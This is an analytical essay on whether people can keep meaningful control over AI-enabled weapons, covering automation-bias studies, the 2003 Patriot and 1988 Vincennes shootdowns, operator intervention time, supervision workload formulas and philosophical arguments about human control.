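4. Software selects a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it within a limited time.
5. Software selects and attacks without a person.

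Sharkey considers level 1 ideal, accepts level 2 if the person actually deliberates, and rejects the rest. The six munitions are at level 4. The "approve" setting would move them only to level 3, which Sharkey rejects because approving a single suggestion invites automation bias.

The four properties come from *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book for general readers, which covers judgement in general and has little to do with people who check machines. An experiment by Mary Cummings, which Sharkey also cites, is more relevant because it tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. This supports Sharkey's objection to level 3, but it does not establish that fast thinking caused the drop in accuracy.

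Holbrook's results fit the explanation badly in two ways. The photograph stayed on the screen for as long as the student wanted, so nobody had to decide in a hurry. Automatic reasoning is also supposed to suppress doubt, but the students who gave in to the robot rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100 before they changed their answer and 48 after. Because they remained unsure, their deference looks less like a snap judgement than a considered guess that the robot knew better. If people can defer deliberately, more time to deliberate will not always stop them.

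### Who defers, and to whom

People may also defer to a machine simply because it gives advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) compared advice from an AI with the same advice from a human analyst, in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

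Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't directly comparable to Holbrook's 58.3%, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed, while Horowitz and Kahn also counted agreements. If the adviser disagreed in half of the rounds, and people almost never changed an answer that the adviser shared, then participants changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements.

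People changed their answer more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. People who did well in practice changed their answer less often. Those with a perfect practice score changed it 18% of the time on an AI's advice, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

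Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. This group changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

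The curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether the advice they accepted was good or bad, so someone who changed 16% of the time might be well calibrated or merely stubborn. Some evidence suggests good calibration. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But the differences are modest, and few people had deep knowledge. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions fully correctly.

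An operator may work with the same system for months, whereas a survey lasts minutes. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then faced an invented war dilemma with five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Later it recommended protecting civilians, even though more people would die.

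After the first recommendation, 30 cadets (48%) changed their choice, and the robot and the human assistant were almost equally persuasive. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended up with their original choice.

Cadets said they were just following the assistant in at most 8% of their explanations. Most gave reasons of their own, such as the number of lives saved or a soldier's duty to accept risk. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Tossell and colleagues conclude that the advice changed how cadets weighed the considerations rather than simply making them obey.

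This may well be right, but a written explanation is weak evidence about what changed someone's mind. A cadet might defer first and find a reason afterwards, or might not want to admit to deferring. Every cadet received advice, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds just by thinking about the dilemma again. Because the dilemma had no correct answer, the study measured influence, which is broader than automation bias.

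Neither study found that people always follow a machine more readily than a person. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to an adviser who seems competent. Machines would still need separate attention, because an army can install the same faulty system at many posts.

### Haste and expertise

The evidence is mixed on whether people lean more on a machine when they are in a hurry. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates in view. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but at a rate of about 7%, experts abandoned a correct estimate because the AI's was wrong. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but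 it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which people short of time relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave them less time and also obscured the aircraft more, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Similarly, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that some overloaded users accept whatever the system recommends while others avoid using it, and nobody yet understands why.

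For the munitions, the default setting partly settles the question, because the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. An overloaded doctor who ignores the software relies on their own diagnosis instead, whereas an operator who ignores it lets the attack proceed. Being too rushed to check the software therefore has the same effect as trusting it, even if the operator distrusts everything on the screen.

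Expertise seems to help, though not reliably. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and Kahn and colleagues found West Point cadets less prone to bias than similar members of the public. But according to Ziadeh and Knoche, studies in other fields have produced conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias at all. The eightfold gap between the pathologists' 7% and the figure for Holbrook's students can't be attributed to expertise alone, because the pathologists' AI was useful and the students' robot was guessing, so the two groups did not receive the same amount of bad advice.

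The disagreement may arise partly because being an expert at a task differs from knowing how a machine fails at it. A pathologist can check the AI's number against a slide, using years of practice at reading slides. An experienced tank spotter looking at a covered truck from above has less visual information to judge by, and may not know which patches of ground mislead the classifier.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

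During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because units were used to relying on automated settings. Sharkey, who dates the shootdowns to 2004, cites them as an example of what happens when people have only a short time to veto an attack. But according to the British Ministry of Defence's report on the Tornado, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves, which is closer to Sharkey's level 3.

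Late on 22 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, headed straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic challenge, which the aircraft's identification equipment should have answered automatically. The equipment had failed, probably because it had lost power, and no cockpit warning alerted the airmen. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

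The British board of inquiry found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered general kinds of threat but not how to recognise a false alarm. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and in line with existing procedures. The case illustrates misplaced trust rather than a lapse in attention, since the crew were doing what the army had taught them.

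Engineers had written the computer's criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, but the board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it chose its own targets. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of electronic challenge that all coalition aircraft used.

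Studying the same data for longer would have given the crew little reason to think the symbol on their display was an aircraft. More time would have helped mainly by bringing new data, such as the change in flight path. A crew who doubted the computer might have waited a while for that data, but the delay could have killed them if the symbol had represented a real anti-radiation missile.

### The *Vincennes* in 1988

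On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing the roughly 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. But according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so people had to make that judgement. Aegis did track the plane's movement correctly. Its recordings, along with information from a nearby American ship, the *Sides*, showed the airliner climbing steadily from take-off.

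The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. An operator picked up a military identification signal and reported the plane as an F-14, and most of the air-defence team accepted this. The operator had to move the equipment's search range by hand to follow a plane, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight. The ship repeatedly radioed warnings and got no answer.

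In the last minute or so before firing, a crew member relaying tactical information reported several times that the plane was descending towards the ship. That crew member's own display would have shown it climbing. The senior air-defence officer passed the report on to the captain without checking the readout directly in front of him. A psychiatrist and a physiologist examined the discrepancy for the investigation. One explanation they offered was "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way reject information that doesn't fit.

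A retelling in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* offers another explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number, and the captain asked about the old number, which now belonged to an American jet that really was descending. A local history page is weak evidence, but if the account is true, the crew gave the captain correct information about the wrong plane, and the system's design deserves more of the blame than the crew's state of mind.

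Even on the official account, "algorithm aversion" is a poor label. The crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded correct data from Aegis because they trusted each other, and there is little sign that any of them distrusted the system. The air-defence officer told investigators that he had worked with his colleagues, knew they were reliable and had no reason to doubt them. Someone with automation bias might give much the same reasons for trusting software. The crew also first came to believe the aircraft was an F-14 when they accepted a signal from their equipment without question.

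The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report that the plane was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the matter, because the plane was heading for the ship and had not answered the warnings. Both were judging their own side, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran. But both accepted that the crew had misreported the altitude, so that finding does not depend on which of them judged the captain correctly.

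The two mistakes about the plane had different causes. Misreporting its altitude was mainly a cognitive failure, since the correct altitude was available, though the display made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and he was focused on the gunboats. Misidentifying the type of aircraft reflected an epistemic limit, because no screen showed it.

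The crew detected the plane seven minutes and five seconds before the captain decided to fire. The captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision, and Crist estimated that the captain really had less than one minute to decide. Checking a readout takes a few seconds, so someone could still have seen that the plane was climbing. Identifying it as an airliner would probably have taken longer than the captain believed he could wait.

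## When there is too little time to intervene

An operator with good evidence who pays full attention to it can still fail to stop a wrong attack, because looking, thinking and acting take time. An abort succeeds only if, within the intervention window, the operator notices the nomination, understands what the munition has found and decides to abort, and the command reaches the munition and takes effect. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) treats people's chance to override the software in time to prevent harm as part of what makes control meaningful.

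### One second too late

Suppose that stopping an attack in the invented example takes:

- 3 seconds to notice the nomination
- 5 seconds to understand what the video shows
- 6 seconds to decide
- 2 seconds for the abort command to reach the munition and take effect

The steps take 16 seconds in total, but the charge lands after 15. The operator recognises the farmer's truck and decides to spare it, but is one second too late to stop the strike. The same happens with every other false nomination, so the mission destroys about 20 civilian vehicles, the same number as it would without an operator. A sharper picture or a more sceptical operator would change this only by speeding up one of the steps.

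An operator who skips the other steps and aborts every attack as soon as a nomination appears needs only 3 + 2 = 5 seconds, well within the window. The manufacturer could therefore truthfully say that the operator can abort any attack, even though the operator doesn't have time to find out whether an attack should be aborted.

An operator won't take exactly 16 seconds every time. If 16 seconds were the average, the operator would save some civilian vehicles, but mostly obvious ones like a yellow school bus, which takes less time to identify than a covered truck. A short window is therefore most harmful in ambiguous cases, where human judgement is most useful.

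A loud alarm might cut the time to notice from 3 seconds to 1, and the total to 14 seconds. That would be enough if the operator had only one nomination to handle, but there are six munitions, and their nominations can overlap.

### How many munitions can one person supervise?

Engineers have a standard estimate of how many robots one person can supervise, called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set out an early version. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to put it right:

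fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Six munitions together make about one nomination a minute, so each makes one about every 360 seconds. Each nomination occupies the operator for 14 seconds, because the radio link and the munition take up the last 2 of the 16 seconds. While one munition flies alone for 360 seconds, the operator can handle nominations from almost 26 others. The "plus one" counts the first munition, so the fan-out is about 27.

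So the formula allows one operator to handle 27 munitions, even though that operator would miss the deadline with just one. It compares the total amount of work with the total time available and includes no deadline for any single task. That is reasonable for a robot that loses little by waiting, such as a rover stuck behind a rock, but a munition will attack if the operator doesn't attend to it in time.

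Average workload also doesn't show how tasks bunch together. The munitions' operator is busy for only 14 seconds in every 60, or about 23% of the time. But if nominations arrive at random, about 9 of the 39 will arrive while the operator is still dealing with an earlier one, and will wait about nine seconds on average. Even with the alarm, which leaves one second to spare, about seven of them would wait too long for the operator to stop the attack.

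Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that estimates of fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can control, have to include the time vehicles spend waiting. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a second vehicle that needs help must wait its turn. A vehicle may also wait because the operator hasn't realised that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added both kinds of waiting to the interaction time, which lowers the estimate.

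They tested the idea on 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, who each supervised four simulated drones on missions to destroy air defences. The drones had one of four levels of automation. At the highest, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This was much like the munitions, but gave the operator twice as long to intervene. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% at this level and by up to 67% at the others.

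Operators hadn't yet noticed the problem during 63% of the waiting time when the mission needed few changes, and 72% when it needed many. People whose software recommended changes to the schedule did badly on the busier missions because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people were tested at each level of automation, so the percentages could be well off, but they suggest that noticing a nomination would take longer than the 3 seconds allowed in the example.

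For the munitions, even the corrected formula is misleading. Nominations wait about two seconds on average, including those that don't wait at all, and adding this to the interaction time lowers the fan-out only from 27 to about 23. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time, a point the operator would reach with 18 munitions. All three numbers measure how much work a person can keep up with, not whether they can finish a given task in 15 seconds.

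Even for their intended purpose, the two most common fan-out formulas are too optimistic. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that both overestimate how many robots people actually manage. One reason is that neglect time doesn't distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can, and the larger the gap between the two, the fewer robots the person can handle. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning tasks such as handling a test tube would keep one helper busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages don't limit the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times.

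### One person and a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" The evidence comes from an exercise that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held at a US Army training site in November 2021. Small drones and ground robots, some real and some simulated, searched a mock town for hazards and targets. One person, the swarm commander, directed them through a virtual-reality headset.

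Every five seconds, the researchers estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1%, counted as overload, but these were concentrated in the hardest moments. The share rose to 16.2% during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, with as many robots as possible in motion. Shortly afterwards, the commander was overloaded for 3 minutes and 35 seconds while trying to work out how many robots were still active, the longest unbroken overload in that day's session. In the same time, the six munitions would make three or four nominations.

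The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped build the system. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an older model instead of measuring it, even though watching is a large part of a supervisor's job.

The commanders also did a different job from the munitions' operator. The robots recognised targets by printed codes that cameras could read easily, so nobody had to decide whether a truck was military. Adams told Oregon State University that commanders selected a "play", as an American football quarterback does, rather than driving each vehicle. One commander felt "red lined" when the system couldn't be trusted to choose vehicles automatically and the commander had to work one vehicle at a time. The study is therefore good evidence that one person can give orders to a hundred robots in groups. It provides little evidence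 about whether that person could check each robot's decisions in a limited time, which the commander's complaint suggests would be much harder.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found a lower limit for closer supervision. Six professional pilots oversaw up to 15 simulated drones that were inspecting buildings. They kept track of the situation with 5 to 10 drones, but with more they tended to wait for alerts and react to them. That can work if the drones reliably report their own problems, but a munition that has mistaken a farm truck for a military one won't report the mistake, because it hasn't detected it.

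The number of vehicles an operator oversees can also change during a mission, as some crash or the operator takes over a colleague's. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. People tended to report more effort when the number of drones had fallen slightly since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same, as though they still felt the effort of the harder clip. Small changes made little difference to accuracy, but jumps of eight or more drones lowered it.

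These were short online tasks without targets or weapons, and the effects of small changes were modest. Still, the results suggest that an operator who suddenly inherits a colleague's munitions will perform worst in the first few seconds, and there may be no more time than that. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately use large changes to clear the leftover effort, but with weapons this would be sensible only when the number of weapons is going down.

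### When the signal is late or lost

The example allows 2 seconds for the abort to arrive and take effect, which assumes a good radio link. Enemark notes that sending video and commands between continents by satellite adds a few seconds, leaving less time to abort if a civilian walks into the target area. If the link added 2 seconds in each direction, the munitions' operator would need 20 seconds instead of 16.

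One answer is to move the supervisor closer. Several air forces are developing "loyal wingman" drones, which fly beside a fighter jet and take instructions from its pilot. The shorter link is faster and harder to jam. However, the pilot is also flying and perhaps fighting, and Enemark cites doubts, raised in one analysis, about whether pilots in action have time to manage drones as well. A distracted pilot could easily lose the seconds that the shorter link saves.

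Delays can be much longer than a few seconds. During the swarm exercise, the robots' position reports were sometimes at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," one commander told Adams and colleagues. An operator with that delay would first see a nomination about 15 seconds after the munition had carried out the attack. On another day, the network needed repeated restarts during the first hour and a half. These problems occurred on an American base, where no enemy was trying to interfere.

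If the link fails completely, the operator cannot stop the attack however long the window is, and the result depends on what the weapon does without instructions. The six munitions go on attacking, because they receive no signal whether the operator agrees, is still deciding or has sent an abort that never got through. With the "approve" setting they would hold their fire, even though that setting does little for the operator's judgement. But an enemy could disable a weapon on the "approve" setting just by jamming the link, which gives armies a strong reason to prefer munitions that need no approval.

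### Defending a ship

Some weapons cannot do their job if they have to wait for a person. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 4.8 kilometres in the 16 seconds that the munitions' operator needs. Watts's evidence to the British Parliament, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, notes that the Phalanx gun needs no immediate human supervision once it is in automatic mode. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that a person adds delay and makes the defence less likely to hit the missile.

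The crew's main decision is therefore when to switch on the automatic mode. This can be reasonable when almost anything fast and inbound is a missile and a delay could sink the ship. The munitions, by contrast, search among 49 civilian vehicles for every military one, and if they wait another minute, the target will probably just drive away.

Armies risk carrying the habits of missile defence over to weapons that don't need them. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode, 2021) summarises a study by Bode and Tom Watts of 28 air defence systems, which concluded that decades of automation had gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations, and that this reduction set a bad precedent for what counts as control.

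The Patriot's shootdown of a British Tornado in 2003 is not a clear case of too little time to intervene. *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, by the American campaign group ARI, says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. But the British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, which was enough to act on a doubt if they had had one.

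### Deadlines from outside and deadlines from above

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time scarcity. Scarcity is inherent when the situation imposes the deadline, as an incoming missile does, and induced when an organisation creates the deadline, for example by pressing people to keep up with their software. Planners have to work around inherent scarcity, but an organisation can usually end scarcity it has induced.

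The munitions' 15-second window is mostly the result of a choice someone made when designing or setting up the weapon, and they could have chosen 60 seconds. A loitering munition can circle, and a parked truck doesn't have to be attacked within 15 seconds. Targets do move, so a longer window would probably let some military vehicles escape, but the commander can weigh that loss in advance.

### Nuclear early warning

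Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as their example of inherent scarcity. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In that time, a government has to establish whether the attack is real and decide what to do. Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to process sensor data faster, giving leaders more of that time.

Warning software gives leaders more time only if it saves more time than checking it adds. Suppose it raises the alarm four minutes sooner than analysts would, but confirming its answer takes six minutes longer than confirming theirs. The leaders then have two minutes less than they would without the software.

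Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons to expect that checking alarms will be slow. Good test results don't guarantee that a particular alarm is right, so someone has to verify each one. The software may make mistakes that no person would make, so the people checking it cannot rely on their experience of human error. And because the software is opaque, finding out why it raised an alarm takes time.

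The low base rate of real attacks is another reason to check every alarm. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so every alarm of such an attack has been false. Even with an excellent detector, the next alarm would probably be false too, at least in peacetime, so a government that skipped the check to save time would be taking an enormous risk.

AI might still save time here. Analysts already have to check alarms from radars and satellites, so the effect depends on how much extra checking the software requires, and Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements of that. Software that only helped to confirm or dismiss alarms from other sensors might even make the checking faster. But until someone has measured the rest of the process, a government cannot assume that faster detection gives its leaders more time.

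### Reported targeting in Gaza

Amoroso and colleagues illustrate induced scarcity with Israel's reported use of decision-support systems in Gaza. They rely on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call into software known as Gospel and Lavender. Anonymous sources said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One compared the work to a factory, said there was "no time to delve deep into the target", and complained that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the person Lavender had marked was male.

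Twenty seconds is more than the 14 that the munitions' operator needs to notice, understand and decide, but that operator only has to compare a label with a picture of a truck. Deciding whether a particular person is a fighter means looking at records and asking where they came from, and 20 seconds is too short for that. The time a review needs depends on the question, so no fixed number of seconds can guarantee an adequate review.

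In these accounts, superiors and the length of the list put reviewers under time pressure, not the targets themselves. A single reviewer working a ten-hour shift could spend six minutes on each of a hundred targets, and an army can assign more reviewers. If reviewers really spent 20 seconds on each target, either the lists were much longer than a hundred a day or someone had decided that 20 seconds was enough.

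The 20-second figure is disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing 2024 reporting by Dwoskin, write that early accounts that reviewers had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required before an attack. They make the point in a footnote and give no other figure for how long a review took.

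The two accounts are partly compatible, since commanders who accept weak evidence have little reason to allow time for long reviews. However, the accounts suggest different remedies. More time would help if the reviewers were rushed, but if the commanders set the standard of evidence too low, a reviewer with an hour to spare would still approve the same people because the evidence would meet that standard. Neither account is well enough supported to establish how long reviews usually took.

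### Maven in the Iran war

The United States has also used decision-support software to speed up targeting. According to Kahn and colleagues, who rely on reporting by Manson, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Information reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, 20 people in one US Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

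These reports describe how quickly Maven prepared information for a decision, but not how long anyone then spent deciding. An army that saves several hours on each target can use that time to check the target more carefully or to move on to the next one. The number of targets suggests that the Americans used at least some of the time to move on. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each of them handles a hundred times as many targets. That may be harmless if the software has taken over only searching and copying, but not if the other 1,980 people also caught mistakes.

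More time before the strike on the school in Minab could have helped only if someone had used it to look beyond the outdated target file, which might have turned up the analyst's note from 2019. It is not clear from the reported causes whether anyone was too rushed to look.

Amoroso and colleagues expect competition to make all this worse, because armies fear falling behind an enemy who decides faster. One army's choice to speed up can then force the other to decide faster too, as when an attacker launches more drones at shorter notice. That is a serious argument for fast air defences, but a poor one for hurrying the review of a building as a target, because the building will still be there after another hour of checking.

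## Does it follow that human control is impossible?

The operator of the six munitions may not know what a nominated truck is, may trust the label over the picture, and has 15 seconds for a task that takes 16. Schwarz concludes from limits like these that people cannot count on keeping morally meaningful control over weapons that use AI. Other authors accept much of the same evidence but disagree with the conclusion. Some reply that people can exercise control earlier or build it into the weapon, and one argues that human control was never as good as its defenders suppose.

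### Schwarz's argument

Schwarz writes about weapons that use AI to find and select targets while a person remains somewhere in the chain of decisions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Morally meaningful control over a lethal act requires adequate knowledge, a decision that is the agent's own, and room to deliberate.
2. Weapons that use AI erode all three together.
3. Therefore nobody can ensure the conditions for moral agency when people fight with such weapons.

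The account of control draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* sets out when people are responsible for what they do. Responsible agents see themselves as people others can hold to account. They know enough to foresee the likely results of their actions, and they decide through a process that is their own, without duress or undue influence. Schwarz adds that ethical reasoning takes time.

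The claim that AI erodes all three rests on the epistemic, cognitive and temporal limits, with some additions. An operator who knows a commander's background and prejudices can judge whether to challenge an order that falls harder on people with darker skin, but if a classifier has the same bias, that bias is hidden in the training data. People also tend to credit opaque machines with intentions and treat them as experts, which gives the machines' recommendations undue authority. Those recommendations also feel urgent, because the software both predicts what will happen and prescribes a response.

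This rests on Schwarz's argument that weapons shape how their users reason as well as carrying out their decisions, though people commonly think of weapons as neutral tools. An American targeting system for ground vehicles, for example, presents the operator with a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The operator may choose freely but is now thinking about those objects and not about others. If Schwarz is right, telling operators to take charge will not restore their control, because the system has already influenced what they notice and which responses seem reasonable.

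Schwarz does not want diplomats to abandon meaningful human control. As a legal concept, it can secure a minimum of human involvement and counter the idea that full autonomy is inevitable. This fits the rest of the argument, because a standard that nobody fully meets can still rule out the weapons that fall furthest short.

The conclusion that human control is impossible can mean two things. It can mean that control is never guaranteed, which is true of every weapon, since nobody can *ensure* that even a soldier with a rifle has adequate knowledge and time to think. Or it can mean that autonomous weapons regularly deprive people of control whatever they do to keep it. This second claim is specific to AI, but it would be true only if the limits affected everyone involved, including people who make their decisions long before the attack.

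### Fast decisions and borrowed ones

Human control requires time to deliberate at some point, but not always in the last few seconds before a decision. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, counts it as meaningful human control when a fighter pilot has only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. That seems right if the pilot has trained for the situation and has clear rules about when to fire, because much of the deliberation has already happened.

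A person who relies on a machine can still own the resulting decision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) illustrates Fischer and Ravizza's idea of ownership with a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows the coin is random and has to answer for the result. Influences such as brainwashing or subliminal persuasion defeat ownership because they bypass a person's judgement. By this standard, a commander who knowingly relies on a classifier owns the decision to do so. But while everyone knows a coin's odds, a commander may have no idea how often the classifier is wrong in a new region.

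In the experiments on deference, Holbrook's participants often gave way to a robot that was guessing, but the military cadets who changed their minds on a robot's advice mostly gave reasons of their own. These results don't show that machines generally bypass judgement, so Schwarz's point about influence identifies a risk rather than a general loss of agency. Making decisions earlier may not avoid that risk, because planners work with software too.

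### A pilot who never sees the target

In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Merel Ekelhof, who studied targeting partly through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, describes a routine mission. An F-16 pilot has orders to drop GPS-guided bombs on a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. The pilot receives a file with a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of likely civilian harm and a recommended mix of weapons. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range, a computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot does not see the compound, gather intelligence about it or work out whether the attack is lawful.

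This is uncomfortably close to Article 36's example of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Ekelhof thinks that whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question, and that people should ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its important targeting decisions. Different people choose objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and set restrictions, so control is distributed among them. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* makes a similar point about an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. It argues that looking only at the operator leaves out the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that area.

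Planning avoids some of the limits. Staff who examine a target over several days have time to deliberate and can look for evidence that would never appear on an operator's screen. But many people can take part in a decision without anyone controlling it well, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

The planners in Ekelhof's example also knew which compound the bomb would hit. The munitions' commander approves only a class of objects, and the classifier later determines which vehicles seem to belong to it. The commander's judgement is therefore only as good as the predictions of what will be in the area and how the classifier will respond to it. Both predictions may be wrong when the vehicles and terrain are unfamiliar, even if the commander planned carefully.

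Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that armed forces have attacked classes of target for decades. He gives the example of the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter can launch it after a sonar contact, and it then seeks out any submarine within range. This shows that people can control an attack on a class of target in the right surroundings. The sea contains few civilian objects that a torpedo might mistake for a submarine, whereas 49 of every 50 vehicles in the munitions' search area are civilian.

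### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an advance control directive, which would set out what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. It is a military counterpart to the advance care directive, in which people record the treatments they would refuse, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, if they became unable to decide for themselves.

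The commander would first work with the weapon in simulation. The simulation would slow down a weapon that acts in milliseconds so that the commander could think through each decision, and speed up one that patrols the ocean for weeks so that the commander didn't lose interest. Lawyers, engineers and experienced officers would help work through the scenarios. The commander would then sign a directive covering the weapon's weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is approved for, the permitted missions, the acceptable risks and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the weapon would compare what it sensed with the scenarios in the directive and act within the directive's limits.

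Devitt also takes from medicine the idea that consent depends on information. A commander who was given incomplete information has not validly consented, just as a patient who was misled has not. This requirement could be very useful for the six munitions, because someone would have to write down that the mission will probably destroy about 20 civilian vehicles, and a commander might well refuse to sign.

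Devitt acknowledges weaknesses in the model. Plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and real decisions rarely match the ones people imagined. Military plans break down too, and enemies try to disrupt them. A sensor could classify cardboard cut-outs as an enemy truck with 95% confidence. It is still unclear whether autonomous weapons are predictable enough for such directives. Devitt responds that armies can restrict machines to tasks that people can plan for. Less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes that disable a ship.

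Another difference is that doctors and relatives read a patient's directive at the bedside and can notice when the situation is not the one the patient had in mind, while a munition has to detect this with the same classifier whose mistakes are the problem. If it misclassifies a farmer's truck as a military one, it will also classify the attack as fitting the directive. A time limit would still work, because it doesn't depend on the classifier, but it can't distinguish one truck from another. The farmer also never agreed to the directive, as the patient did.

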